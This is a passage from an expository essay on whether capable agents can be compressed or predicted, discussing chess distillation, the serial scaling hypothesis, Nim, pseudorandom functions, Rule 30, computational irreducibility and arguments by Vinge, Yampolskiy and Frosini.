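For natural data, Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and small images, using networks of up to 160 million parameters. Text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest, with more than 99% of the information in the images counting as random. They also derived a formula for larger datasets from published scaling laws, which relate a network's loss to its size and training data. As the budget grows, the estimated epiplexity of a dataset of D tokens (words or pieces of words) approaches

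S = β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1 − β)

where β and D₀ are constants fitted to each kind of data. For language, β is 0.285 and D₀ is 1.49 billion. A trillion tokens then give about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes, while the part that counts as random is about thirty times larger. The formula uses the cruder method, so the true figure may be several times smaller.

Even a few gigabytes would be several times more than the human genome's 750 megabytes, which supports the view that a grown agent with broad knowledge needs a long description. But the estimate applies only to observers with realistic amounts of computation. Finzi and colleagues point out that with vastly more, a much shorter program might produce the same data by simulating physics.

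### Whether language models find short programs

An agent with a long description can still find short descriptions of other things. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) tested whether leading language models could do this. They gave each model 100 short binary sequences and asked for a formula that reproduces each one. A correct answer earned full weight if it captured a pattern, a tenth of that if it listed the positions of the ones, and a hundredth if it printed the sequence. They adjusted the score for how compressed the formula was, so the best possible total was 1.

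| Model | Captured a pattern | Listed positions | Printed the sequence | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| o1-mini | 0% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.034 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| Gemini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |

GPT-4.5 reproduced every sequence but scored only 0.042, because none of its answers were of the kind that receives full weight. In a separate test with longer-established programming languages and some obscure ones, most of ChatGPT's correct programs also just printed the target.

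The low scores depend partly on how Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues define success. They treat compression as comprehension and measure it with their own method, which estimates complexity by running a very large number of small programs. They give that method a perfect score of 1.000, which they say it achieves "by design", so the gap between 0.042 and 1 does not come from a comparison of independent methods. Printing the sequence verbatim is also often the right answer when it is short, because most strings are incompressible and even a real pattern may take longer to state than a string of a few dozen bits.

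The models did much better on sequences of whole numbers, which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute to memorised formulas. Memorisation is a good reason to exclude those sequences from a test of discovery. The exclusion matters less if the question is whether a model can supply short programs, because a remembered formula for the Fibonacci numbers is just as short as one the model has worked out.

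Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that further progress in AI requires combining language models with symbolic methods. Their results are too narrow to support this, since they come from one kind of puzzle and from models released in early 2025 or earlier. The test also measures what a model can compress, so it doesn't show how far the model itself can be compressed.

### How distillation works

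The most direct way to find out whether a simpler system can reproduce an agent's behaviour is to try to build one. In distillation, an engineer runs a teacher model on many inputs and records its outputs. If possible, the engineer records the teacher's probability for every option as well as its final choice, because the probabilities show how close the alternatives were. The engineer then trains a student model, which starts with random weights, to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's, and compares the two on inputs the student has never seen.

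Distillation can also test whether a capable agent's computation has to happen while it acts. Suppose a teacher searches through thousands of possibilities before each move, and a student matches it with a small, fixed amount of computation. Then the search wasn't needed during play, because training had stored its results in the student's weights. The slow growth law implies that the work still has to be done at some point, and in distillation it is done by running the teacher and training the student. If no student of a practical size can match the teacher, some of the work may have to happen during play.

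### Chess without search

Chess suits this test because the best engines rely on search and almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has recorded. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues distilled the engine Stockfish 16 into a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in the positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

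The largest student model had 270 million parameters in 16 layers. Given a position and a legal move, it predicted which of 128 equal ranges Stockfish's estimate of the move's value would fall into. To play, it evaluated each legal move and chose the one with the highest expected value. It did not search the positions that could follow the opponent's reply.

Against people on the website Lichess, the student reached a blitz rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was only 2299, compared with 2713 for its teacher. Ruoss and colleagues also ran their own tournament and tested the players on 10,000 puzzles, each of which required a full sequence of correct moves:

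| Player | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student with 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Student with 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network alone | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with 400 search simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network alone | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero with 400 search simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
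| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move (the teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Memorisation cannot explain these results, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. The student had learned something that works on new positions, but it was still clearly weaker than its teacher. It was rated 412 points lower, which under the usual rating formula means it would score about 9% in a match against the teacher. Search also raised the ratings of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on similar principles, by more than 400 points each.

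The student also took a lot of compute to run, and Ruoss and colleagues call it impractically slow for computer tournaments. It replaced a search many moves deep with a wide calculation of fixed depth, which needed 270 million parameters.

Some of its failures came from information that the training data left out. The student's input was only the current position, so it could not detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which allows either player to claim a draw. Stockfish reports how many moves a forced checkmate will take, but the training data recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. When the student was winning easily, it could therefore switch between winning plans without completing any of them. For play on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues added a check for repetition and used Stockfish to choose among the best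 moves when the game was overwhelmingly won. The student also made occasional tactical mistakes, which other programs may have exploited more reliably than people did.

Later networks that play without search are stronger. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes networks designed to play well rather than to imitate a particular engine. The 240-million-parameter network recognised a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, and found the only move that reached it. According to Ruoss and colleagues, networks of this design outperform Ruoss's networks of similar size while using less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a 15-layer network from the same project that plays at grandmaster level with a single pass per move. It won all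 five games against a human rated above 2100.

These networks confirm that an agent can store most of what a strong player needs. They do not show that search is useless, because the top-ranked engines still search, using networks like these as a guide.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found, in a large set of experiments with language models, that the best teacher does not always produce the best student. A student's loss depended on the size and training data of both the student and its teacher. For a student with fixed size and training data, improving the teacher helped at first, but beyond a certain point it made the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

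The student's predictions also diverged steadily further from the teacher's as the teacher became more capable. A stronger teacher makes finer distinctions, and a student of fixed size can reproduce a smaller share of them. We would expect this if more capable policies need longer descriptions. The evidence is only indirect, however, because the student might have had room for the teacher's policy and training might have failed to find it.

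### What a single pass cannot do

Another reason some computations resist distillation is that their steps have to happen one at a time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of work from work that many processors can share. A solver can fill in many squares of an easy sudoku independently, but in a hard one each square may depend on the one before it, so adding solvers helps little even if the total work is the same.

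Complexity theorists measure a computation's depth by counting the layers of logic gates in a circuit that performs it. The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no problems that small circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. The larger class TC lets the number of layers grow, but only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC. Most complexity theorists believe that P contains such problems, though nobody has proved it.

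Earlier work cited by Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer, which has a fixed number of layers, can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass, under standard assumptions about its width and numerical precision. Combining a list of n shuffles of five objects into a single shuffle is probably outside TC⁰. A computer can work through the list in order, or it can combine the shuffles in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about log₂ n rounds. A network with a fixed number of layers would in effect have to memorise the answers for long lists. Because there are 120 ways to shuffle five objects, a table for lists of only ten shuffles would need about 6 × 10²⁰ entries.

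The limit applies to a single pass, but a language model that writes out its reasoning makes many passes. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the chain of dependent steps grows with the length of the text. A model with 96 layers can read 32,768 tokens in 96 successive steps, but it needs 3,145,728 steps to write that many tokens. Other work that Liu and colleagues cite proved that a transformer can solve every problem in P if it may write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens. A student model can therefore keep its teacher's serial depth if it learns to reproduce the teacher's written reasoning, but not if it learns only to give the final answer at once. How much reasoning a model can do without writing it down also matters for oversight.

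Liu and colleagues also proved a limit on policies, using an agent that sees two logic circuits and their inputs. One circuit is a plain chain of known length, and the other may be complicated. The agent commits to one circuit and then selects gates from it. If every selected gate outputs 1, its reward is the depth of the deepest one, and otherwise it gets nothing. An experimenter can offer the agent chains of different lengths and find the length at which it begins to prefer the complicated circuit. That length gives a rough estimate of the depth of the complicated circuit's deepest gate that outputs 1. If P is larger than TC, a 1988 theorem implies that computing even a rough estimate of this depth is inherently serial, so no policy with a fixed number of layers can come close to the best reward in every case, however it is trained.

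A short program can carry out the best policy for this task by working through the circuit gate by gate, so the policy is highly compressible. But no single-pass student of practical width can reproduce it. A policy that can be described in few bits may therefore still need many successive steps to run.

The theorem concerns only the worst case, so a parallel method might still handle nearly every circuit that comes up in practice, or give an answer that is good enough. It also covers only families of circuits that a simple procedure can construct. Liu and colleagues impose this condition because a long search can find a small circuit that hides a large amount of computation. Training is such a search, so a trained network may do better on inputs of a particular size than the theorem seems to allow.

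Experiments suggest that serial computation matters in practice, but more for some tasks than others. Liu and colleagues cite a study of simulated robots in which a network with eight layers of 256 units controlled a humanoid body better than one with four layers of 4,096 units. They also cite tests on four sets of mathematics problems, where one long chain of reasoning beat a majority vote among several short ones that used the same total number of tokens.

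The chess results are less clear. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers and kept the number of parameters constant, puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with sixteen and 79.5% with thirty-two. Accuracy was much higher with eight layers than with two or four, but adding more layers made little difference. These networks had only about nine million parameters, so beyond eight layers their accuracy may have been limited by their size rather than by the number of serial steps they could perform.

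### Whether a student predicts its teacher

We could try to predict a teacher by first running a student that usually agrees with it. How well this works depends on how long the prediction has to hold.

Suppose the student picks the same action as the teacher with probability p at each step, and treat the steps as independent. The probability that the two agree throughout a run of n steps is pⁿ:

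| Agreement per step | Runs of 100 steps that match fully | Runs of 1,000 steps that match fully |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

The student needs to agree with the teacher on 99.93% of steps to match half of 1,000-step runs from start to finish. The smaller chess students trained by Ruoss and colleagues chose Stockfish's top move in about 63% of positions. At that rate, the chance of matching it for 40 moves in a row is about one in a hundred million. Some of the mismatches were probably harmless, since several moves can be equally good. A student can therefore play well but be of little use for predicting a whole game move by move.

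Real steps are not independent, and this can change the result in either direction. If the disagreements all fall in a few unusual runs, most runs will match completely. An average agreement of 99% could mean that the student matches the teacher perfectly in 99 of every 100 runs and differs from it at every step of the remaining run. But if the student acts by itself, one different action can lead it into situations that the teacher would never have reached. We can then learn little from its later actions about what the teacher would have done.

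This second problem disappears if the student is given the teacher's real history before each prediction. A student with 99% agreement then predicts the next action correctly 99% of the time, however long the run has lasted. But it cannot forecast a whole run in advance this way.

Average agreement is also a poor measure of agreement in rare situations. Suppose one situation in 100,000 is dangerous, and the student disagrees with the teacher in every dangerous situation but no others. The student's average agreement is 99.999%, and it matches the teacher throughout 99% of 1,000-step runs, yet it mispredicts what the teacher does whenever there is danger. A test on 10,000 random situations would probably miss the problem, because there is a 90% chance that none of them would be dangerous.

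Distillation does little to correct such errors. A million random training examples would include only about ten of the dangerous situations, so getting all ten wrong would hardly affect the student's average loss. Similarly, if inherently serial problems that need a long chain of steps are rare, a single-pass student can agree with its teacher almost everywhere and still fail on them. The capacity gap adds to the problem, because a student of fixed size diverges further from its teacher as the teacher becomes more capable.

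## Why a compressible policy can be hard to predict, and the reverse

It might seem that a policy with a short description must be easy to predict and one with a long description hard. In fact the two properties vary independently, and players of two simple games are enough to fill all four combinations:

| | Predictable results | Unpredictable results |
|---|---|---|
| Short policy | A Nim player that always uses the leftmost heap offering a winning move | A matching-pennies player with a 256-bit secret key |
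| Long policy | A Nim player that chooses among winning moves by a huge random table | A matching-pennies player with a stored list of a billion coin tosses |

### Certain to win, by moves nobody can guess

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory* (Bouton, 1901) shows how to play perfectly. With the heap sizes written in binary, one above the other, a position is safe to leave for the opponent if every column contains an even number of ones.

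Heaps of 4, 5 and 6 are 100, 101 and 110 in binary, so all three columns contain an odd number of ones. The player to move can make all three counts even by swapping the ones and zeros in any one of the numbers. Swapping them in 100 gives 011, which means reducing the heap of 4 to 3. Reducing 5 to 2 or 6 to 1 has the same effect, so all three moves win.

With three heaps, an unsafe position has either one or three winning moves. A winning move has to turn a one into a zero in the leftmost odd column, and that column contains one or three ones. If the heaps can hold up to 1,023 counters each, about 268 million positions have three winning moves.

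Now suppose an agent plays perfectly but chooses among the three moves by looking them up in a table that someone filled in by rolling dice. Each entry takes about 1.58 bits (log₂ 3), so the table holds about 425 million bits, or 53 megabytes, and the policy has no description much shorter than that. Without the table, a forecaster guesses the move correctly a third of the time in these positions. Watching the agent play doesn't help with positions the agent hasn't met yet.

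The agent is nevertheless certain to win from any unsafe starting position. After it leaves a safe position, the opponent has to change exactly one heap, which makes at least one column odd. The agent can then make every column even again. The counters eventually run out, and because the empty table is a safe position and only the agent can leave one, the agent takes the last counter. This proof works whichever winning moves the agent picks, so a forecaster only needs to check the starting position. Bouton calculated that if the three heaps have different random sizes below 16, 35 of the 455 possible starts are safe, so the first player can force a win from twelve starts in thirteen.

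The table is random, so this policy is long but shallow and unsophisticated. A player that always uses the leftmost suitable heap wins just as reliably with a few lines of code. The example therefore proves only that length alone does not make results uncertain. Policies that are long because they contain useful knowledge need a separate argument.

### A short policy with a secret key

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins the round if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. In *Games between Programs* (2026), the physicist Stephen Wolfram studies repeated play between programs that each take all past moves as input and return the next move. A program that always shows heads will lose every round to an opponent that has detected the pattern.

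A player can avoid this with a very short program by using a pseudorandom function. Bogdanov and Rosen, in *Pseudorandom Functions*, define this as a family of functions F_s, one for each secret key s. Anyone who has the key can compute F_s(x) quickly. Without it, no efficient method can tell the function's answers from random ones, even after choosing many inputs x and seeing the answers. The player's rule is

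next move = F_s(all moves so far)

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983), in *How to Construct Random Functions*, showed how to build such a function. Their construction can start from a pseudorandom generator that turns 256 bits into 512. The player runs the generator on the key, then keeps the left half of the output if the first bit of the history is 0 and the right half if it is 1. It runs the generator again on that half, uses the second bit to choose, and so on, so a 300-bit history takes 300 runs. The key and a few lines of code determine the player's response to every history, so the policy's Kolmogorov complexity is at most 256 bits plus a constant.

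A few hundred moves provide enough evidence to predict this player. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 10⁷⁷, and each move rules out about half of the wrong ones. After 300 moves, the chance that any wrong key still fits is less than one in ten trillion. With unlimited time, a forecaster could try every key and then predict each later move perfectly, but there are too many keys to try in practice. Unlimited time would not help against the player with a stored list of coin tosses, because its past moves contain no information about its future ones. A short description therefore guarantees that a modest amount of data is enough for prediction in principle, but not that anyone can do the necessary computing.

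Alan Turing wrote a small program for a computer in Manchester that used 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. In a passage that Bogdanov and Rosen quote, he said he "would defy anyone" to learn enough from the replies to predict new ones.

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Both require P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with quickly checkable answers cannot be solved quickly. If P = NP, a forecaster could quickly find a key that fits the observed moves. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Researchers have regarded it as a warm-up since the late 1970s, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). P ≠ NP was still open at the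 end of that month, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported on the possible consequences for encryption. Even a proof of P ≠ NP might not be enough to show that pseudorandom functions exist, because one-way functions must be hard to reverse in typical cases, not just the worst ones.

The keyed player is not deep, because its description is short and each move takes little time to compute from it. It is unpredictable only because the key is secret, and anyone who obtains the key can predict every move with as little computation as the player uses to make it.

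### Knowing the program without knowing its output

Prediction can be expensive even when nothing is secret. Rule 30, the cellular automaton on which the neural networks of Finzi and colleagues made no progress, has a rule that fits on one line:

new cell = left neighbour XOR (cell OR right neighbour)

Here 1 stands for black and 0 for white, and XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the pattern starts from a single black cell, its centre column begins 1101110011. An agent could use this column as its policy, pressing one button for 1 and another for 0. Someone who knew the agent's program would still have to compute which button it will press at step one million.

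In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram offered $30,000 in total for answers to three questions about the column: whether it ever becomes periodic, whether zeros and ones are equally common in the long run, and whether computing the nth entry takes at least on the order of n steps. Running the rule directly takes about n² cell updates, or a trillion for the millionth entry.

The questions remained open in September 2026. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) rules out a column that settles on a single colour, but leaves every other repeating pattern possible. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some very small shortcuts by showing that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, would need at least 8,191 states to produce the nth entry by reading the binary digits of n from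 the lowest up. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) describes how to look up cells once someone has built a suitable representation of the pattern, but proves no lower limit on the computation needed to find a centre cell from scratch.

The history of pi is a reason for caution about claims that a computation has no shortcut. Until the 1990s, mathematicians assumed that finding the nth digit meant computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a method that skips them, although Wolfram notes that it still takes at least on the order of n steps.

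Some computations provably have no large shortcut. The proof of this, the time hierarchy theorem, uses the same method that Legg used to defeat predictors. Consider a program D that receives the code of another program, runs that program on its own code for a limited number of steps, and returns the opposite answer. No program that always finishes within the limit can match D on every input, because the two disagree when the input is that program's own code. D needs only slightly more time than the limit. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives the example of problems that can be solved in about n² log² n steps but not in n². A similar construction without a time limit proves that no program can solve the halting problem, and undecidability arguments about superintelligence are based on that result.

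Zwirn and Delahaye deduce that nobody can speed up a universal computer by more than a factor of about log² n. So no general method can predict every agent's actions from its program much faster than by running the program. A forecaster who knows what the agent will observe can still run a copy on a faster computer, and a particular agent may still have a shortcut. The theorem also concerns infinite families of inputs, since the fastest program for any single fixed output just prints it.

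Some yes-or-no problems have no fastest program. Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem, from 1967, shows that the gap between one program and a faster one can be as large as we like. For instance, there is a problem for which every program that takes T steps can be replaced by one that takes fewer than log₂ T steps on all but finitely many inputs, and the same is true of the replacement. There is therefore no definite minimum amount of computation needed to predict the answers to such a problem.

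These problems are artificial, and a faster program may exist without anyone being able to find it. Salamon and colleagues emphasise this second point in Blum's work, which they take to mean that no procedure can speed up every computation. They suggest that for some physical processes, the fastest known method of prediction may always be to let the process run. The two theorems together allow both kinds of problem, but we can't use either theorem to determine which kind a given agent's behaviour belongs to.

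### Computational irreducibility and its critics

Wolfram conjectures that most systems with complicated behaviour are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find their state after n steps is to go through every step. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) describes this figuratively as having no formula that gives step n directly. The conjecture is about particular systems, often started from one fixed state, such as rule 30 started from a single black cell. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) points out that ordinary complexity classes do not apply to a single run like this, and distinguishes having no shortcut from having no known shortcut.

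A complicated appearance is weak evidence of irreducibility. Simulating rule 158 for n steps takes about n² updates, but its rows alternate between two simple repeating patterns, so a program can write out the nth row directly in about n steps. Zwirn and Delahaye could see no comparable method for rules 30 and 110. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so no large shortcut can work from every starting row, but one might still work from a particular row.

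Irreducibility is also hard to define. If it required a forecaster to compute exactly the same states as the system, a program that computed slightly altered states and corrected the last one would count as a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye considered calling a system irreducible if its nth state had a logical depth of about n², but this fails for systems that output one bit at a time, since a single bit is never deep. They concluded that irreducibility is a property of the sequence of states rather than of any single state. Under their final definition, a system is irreducible if any program that finds its nth state for every n must compute data from which the earlier states can be recovered quickly. They proved that no program can predict such a system faster than an efficient simulation of it.

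The main criticism is that people rarely need to know the exact state. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this on all 256 of the simplest cellular automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with one coarse cell, and searched for a rule for the coarse cells that always gives the same result as running the original automaton and then coarsening it.

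Coarse-graining succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, looks random in detail. But if we group its cells into blocks of three and count a block as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128, under which a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Solid black regions therefore shrink from both ends. We can work out that a region of 300 black cells will have no all-black blocks left after about 150 steps, without simulating those steps.

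Their result for rule 110 is much less useful. The pattern 01010 can occur only in the starting row, so a forecaster can predict that it will never appear later, but can predict little else from this result. Rule 30 was among the 16 rules for which their method failed, and Israeli and Goldenfeld did not know whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. Even so, 500,025,038 of the first billion entries in rule 30's centre column are ones, so "about half" is an excellent forecast of their frequency.

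*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes further and calls the message of irreducibility misleading. Its example is air in a room, where the molecules move chaotically but a simple law relates pressure, volume and temperature. It attributes irreducibility to our failure to find the right variables. That may be true of many systems, but whether coarse variables help depends on what the forecaster needs to know. The gas law doesn't help predict the position of one molecule.

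### When many actions lead to one result

For agents, the coarse question is often what they will achieve. If the world responds to actions in a fixed way, the probability of a result is

P(result) = Σ P(action sequence), summed over all sequences that lead to it

A forecaster can give every individual sequence a tiny probability and still be almost certain of the result, if nearly all the plausible sequences lead to it.

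*Belief in Intelligence* describes a friend driving Yudkowsky to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. Yudkowsky cannot predict any of the turns but is confident of arriving. If the route has twenty junctions with three exits each, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences of turns. The driver's knowledge of the city may also take many bits to describe and, unlike the random Nim table, it is useful, but the passenger can predict the destination without any of it.

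One commenter on the essay compares the driver to a thermostat. If the thermostat is set to 20°C, we can predict the room's temperature as long as the heating works, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat varies its actions to keep the temperature the same. Similarly, chess ratings estimate who will win without specifying the moves.

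Such forecasts require the forecaster to know the agent's goal. A passenger who is wrong about where the driver wants to go will be wrong about where the car ends up. The goal must also be reachable. Perfect play at Nim guarantees a win from 4, 5 and 6, but not from 3, 5 and 6 against an opponent who also plays perfectly. The agent must also be competent in that domain, which includes knowing enough about it. A good driver with no map of the city might not find the airport.

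Something can tend towards a result without having a goal. Another commenter notes that a pinball will almost certainly end up in the hole at the bottom of the machine, and we can derive this from the chances of each bounce. By contrast, a forecaster who gives each of the driver's three exits an equal chance at every junction would expect the car to wander around the city, because this forecast ignores the goal that connects the turns.

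Matching pennies violates the second condition. The goal is obvious and the keyed player may be as competent as any player can be, but it can't guarantee a win. Showing heads instead of tails always reverses the result of a round, and no later move can undo a loss. If the players are level after 1,000 of 1,001 rounds, the last round decides the winner. A forecaster can predict that the player will almost certainly win between 45% and 55% of the rounds, but who finishes ahead is about as uncertain as a coin toss.

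Knowing an agent's goal may also help little in predicting side effects. A passenger who knows the destination still needs to know the route to tell whether the car will pass a particular house. In Nim, the rule that guarantees the win does not determine how many turns the game will take or which heap will disappear first.

Predictable actions can have unpredictable results. A gambler who always bets one pound on red has one of the shortest policies possible. Anyone can predict the next bet, but not whether it will win, because that depends on the wheel.

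### What depth implies for a forecaster

A policy's depth limits how quickly a forecaster can predict it without having some of the answers built in. Suppose that every program that prints the whole policy within T steps contains at least s bits of redundancy. A forecaster that could predict every action within T steps in total could also print the policy, so its program and stored data would have to contain that redundancy too. It could get the built-in answers by copying them from the agent or by repeating the long computation that produced them. Getting them by luck is unrealistic unless s is small.

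A forecaster who wants every entry in Böck's Connect Four table must either have the stored results or repeat the 47 hours of computing, unless someone finds a faster method. Depth therefore puts a forecaster without the stored results at a disadvantage, but it doesn't make the agent unpredictable to everyone.

The implication covers exact prediction of the whole policy, but a forecaster may need much less. A single move has too few bits to be deep, and someone who picks one of the seven columns at random has a one-in-seven chance of naming the table's opening move. Even most of a deep policy can be easy to predict. Suppose an agent does nothing on 99 steps out of 100 and on the remaining step presses one of two buttons according to the next bit of a deep string. The whole policy is deep, but a forecaster who always predicts "nothing" is right 99% of the time. That forecast is useless if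 only the button presses matter.

An agent's depth also doesn't determine whether a particular property of its behaviour is easy to predict. Some properties, such as the maximum length of a Connect Four game, are obvious from the rules. Others are easy to predict only after someone discovers the reason for them. Without Bouton's rule, a forecaster might have to work through as many as a billion positions to find out who would win at Nim with three heaps of up to 1,023 counters each. The rule only requires writing the three heap sizes in binary and checking whether each column has an even number of ones.

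## The argument that smarter agents are less predictable

The two unpredictable players of matching pennies were not intelligent. One had a secret key and the other had a long list of coin tosses. Several writers argue that intelligence itself causes unpredictability, and that a forecaster less capable than an agent must mispredict some of the agent's actions.

### Vinge's principle

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, noticed that authors run into trouble whenever they write about minds greater than their own. Yudkowsky turned this into a principle about prediction. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that he largely wrote, applies it to the chess computer Deep Blue:

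1. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, you could make that move yourself.
2. You would then play at least as well as Deep Blue.
3. You do not play as well as Deep Blue.
4. So you cannot predict exactly where it would move in every position.

The reasoning is valid, but it applies only to forecasters working "without machine aid" in domains too complicated for perfect play.

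If people can already play a game perfectly, a more intelligent player can't find better moves. In noughts and crosses, for example, a child can predict that a superintelligence will block its opponent's two in a row if it can't win on that turn.

A reader of the entry pointed out that a person could predict Deep Blue by working through its program on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its search. Someone with that much time for each move could also play as well as Deep Blue. The principle therefore still holds, but as a claim about what a forecaster can do in a given time.

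According to Arbital, anyone who builds an agent more capable than themselves therefore has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will do. The same applies to an agent that rewrites its own code to become more capable.

### Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a similar argument as a formal proof:

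1. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
2. Suppose that some person could accurately predict its decisions.
3. That person could then make the same decisions.
4. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
5. This contradicts the definition, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof concerns predicting specific actions "precisely and consistently", even when the forecaster knows the agent's goals. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, class the proof as not fully rigorous because it relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence. They add that it does not rule out imperfect forecasts that are precise enough to be useful.

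The doubtful step is the inference that anyone who can make the same decisions as an agent must be as smart as the agent. Someone with a copy of the agent's program, its inputs and its random seed could predict every decision by running the copy, without understanding any of the decisions. A defender of the proof could correctly reply that the person and the copy together are as smart as the agent, but the person would still have predicted what the agent does.

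Other forecasters don't need a copy of the agent because the situation leaves it only one option. A prisoner who walks out of a cell with one door will use that door, however clever the prisoner is.

A forecaster may also need to predict only some of an agent's decisions. An observer who does not know the code of a safe may still foresee that a locksmith will drive to the house and walk to the safe, which is enough to be waiting there.

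Equal intelligence does not make prediction possible either, since two equally strong chess players regularly surprise each other. Yampolskiy suggests estimating a forecaster's surprise as proportional to the difference in intelligence between the agent and the forecaster. But a grandmaster cannot tell which of thirty poor moves a beginner will choose, even though the grandmaster is the stronger player.

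A weaker claim does hold. Suppose that an agent that does not act at random averages 0.9 points a game against certain opponents. A forecaster who played the moves they predicted for the agent would average 0.4. Whenever every forecast in a game is right, the forecaster's game is identical to the agent's and has the same result. A game is worth at most one point, so the forecaster must get at least one move wrong in at least half of the games. In general,

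P(at least one wrong forecast in a game) ≥ (agent's average − forecaster's average) / (best possible score − worst possible score)

Some of the errors must also lower the forecaster's score, because a forecaster who only confused equally good moves would score as well as the agent. But these errors can be rare. If the agent makes 40 moves a game and the forecaster makes one error every two games, the forecaster could be right about almost 99% of moves. A forecaster with a copy of the agent would score exactly as well as the agent, and the formula would then allow perfect prediction.

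### The pigeonhole argument

Patrizio Frosini (2008), in *Does intelligence imply contradiction?*, uses a counting argument to derive unpredictability. An observer watches an entity in a cellular automaton and can distinguish only a limited number of states of the entity and of its surroundings. Frosini measures the entity's intelligence by the number of steps it survives, and calls the entity contradictory if it reacts differently on two occasions that look identical to the observer.

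1. The observer can distinguish k combinations of entity and surroundings.
2. An entity that survives more than k steps must be in one of these combinations at least twice.
3. If the entity and its surroundings always did the same thing after the same combination, they would repeat one cycle for ever and the entity would never die.
4. The entity does die, and its surroundings do always react in the same way.
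5. So an entity that survives more than k steps must at some point react differently to the same combination.

With ten distinguishable states for the entity and twenty for its surroundings, k is 200. Frosini concludes that "any sufficiently intelligent entity is unpredictable."

Measuring intelligence by survival seems to make a sequoia cleverer than a person. Frosini answers that the test has to take place in a suitable world, where the threats are the problems we care about, such as an opponent's moves in chess. But the proof also works in unsuitable worlds. Suppose an observer can see only whether a candle is lit. The candle burns for an hour and then goes out without any visible warning, which makes it contradictory by Frosini's definition. Yet an observer who always predicts that the candle will still be lit a second later is right 3,599 times out of 3,600, and one who also measured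 its length could predict when it would go out.

The theorem is therefore about observers who see too little, and it applies to intelligent agents when they respond to differences that the observer misses. In one of Frosini's experiments, for example, players guess in advance whether each card in a shuffled ten-card deck will be higher or lower than the one before. The best fixed list of guesses wins for 50,521 of the 3,628,800 possible orders, so a player who wins with more orders than that must change the list between games. A player who had peeked at the deck would change the list to match the cards, which would look inconsistent to an observer who hadn't seen them.

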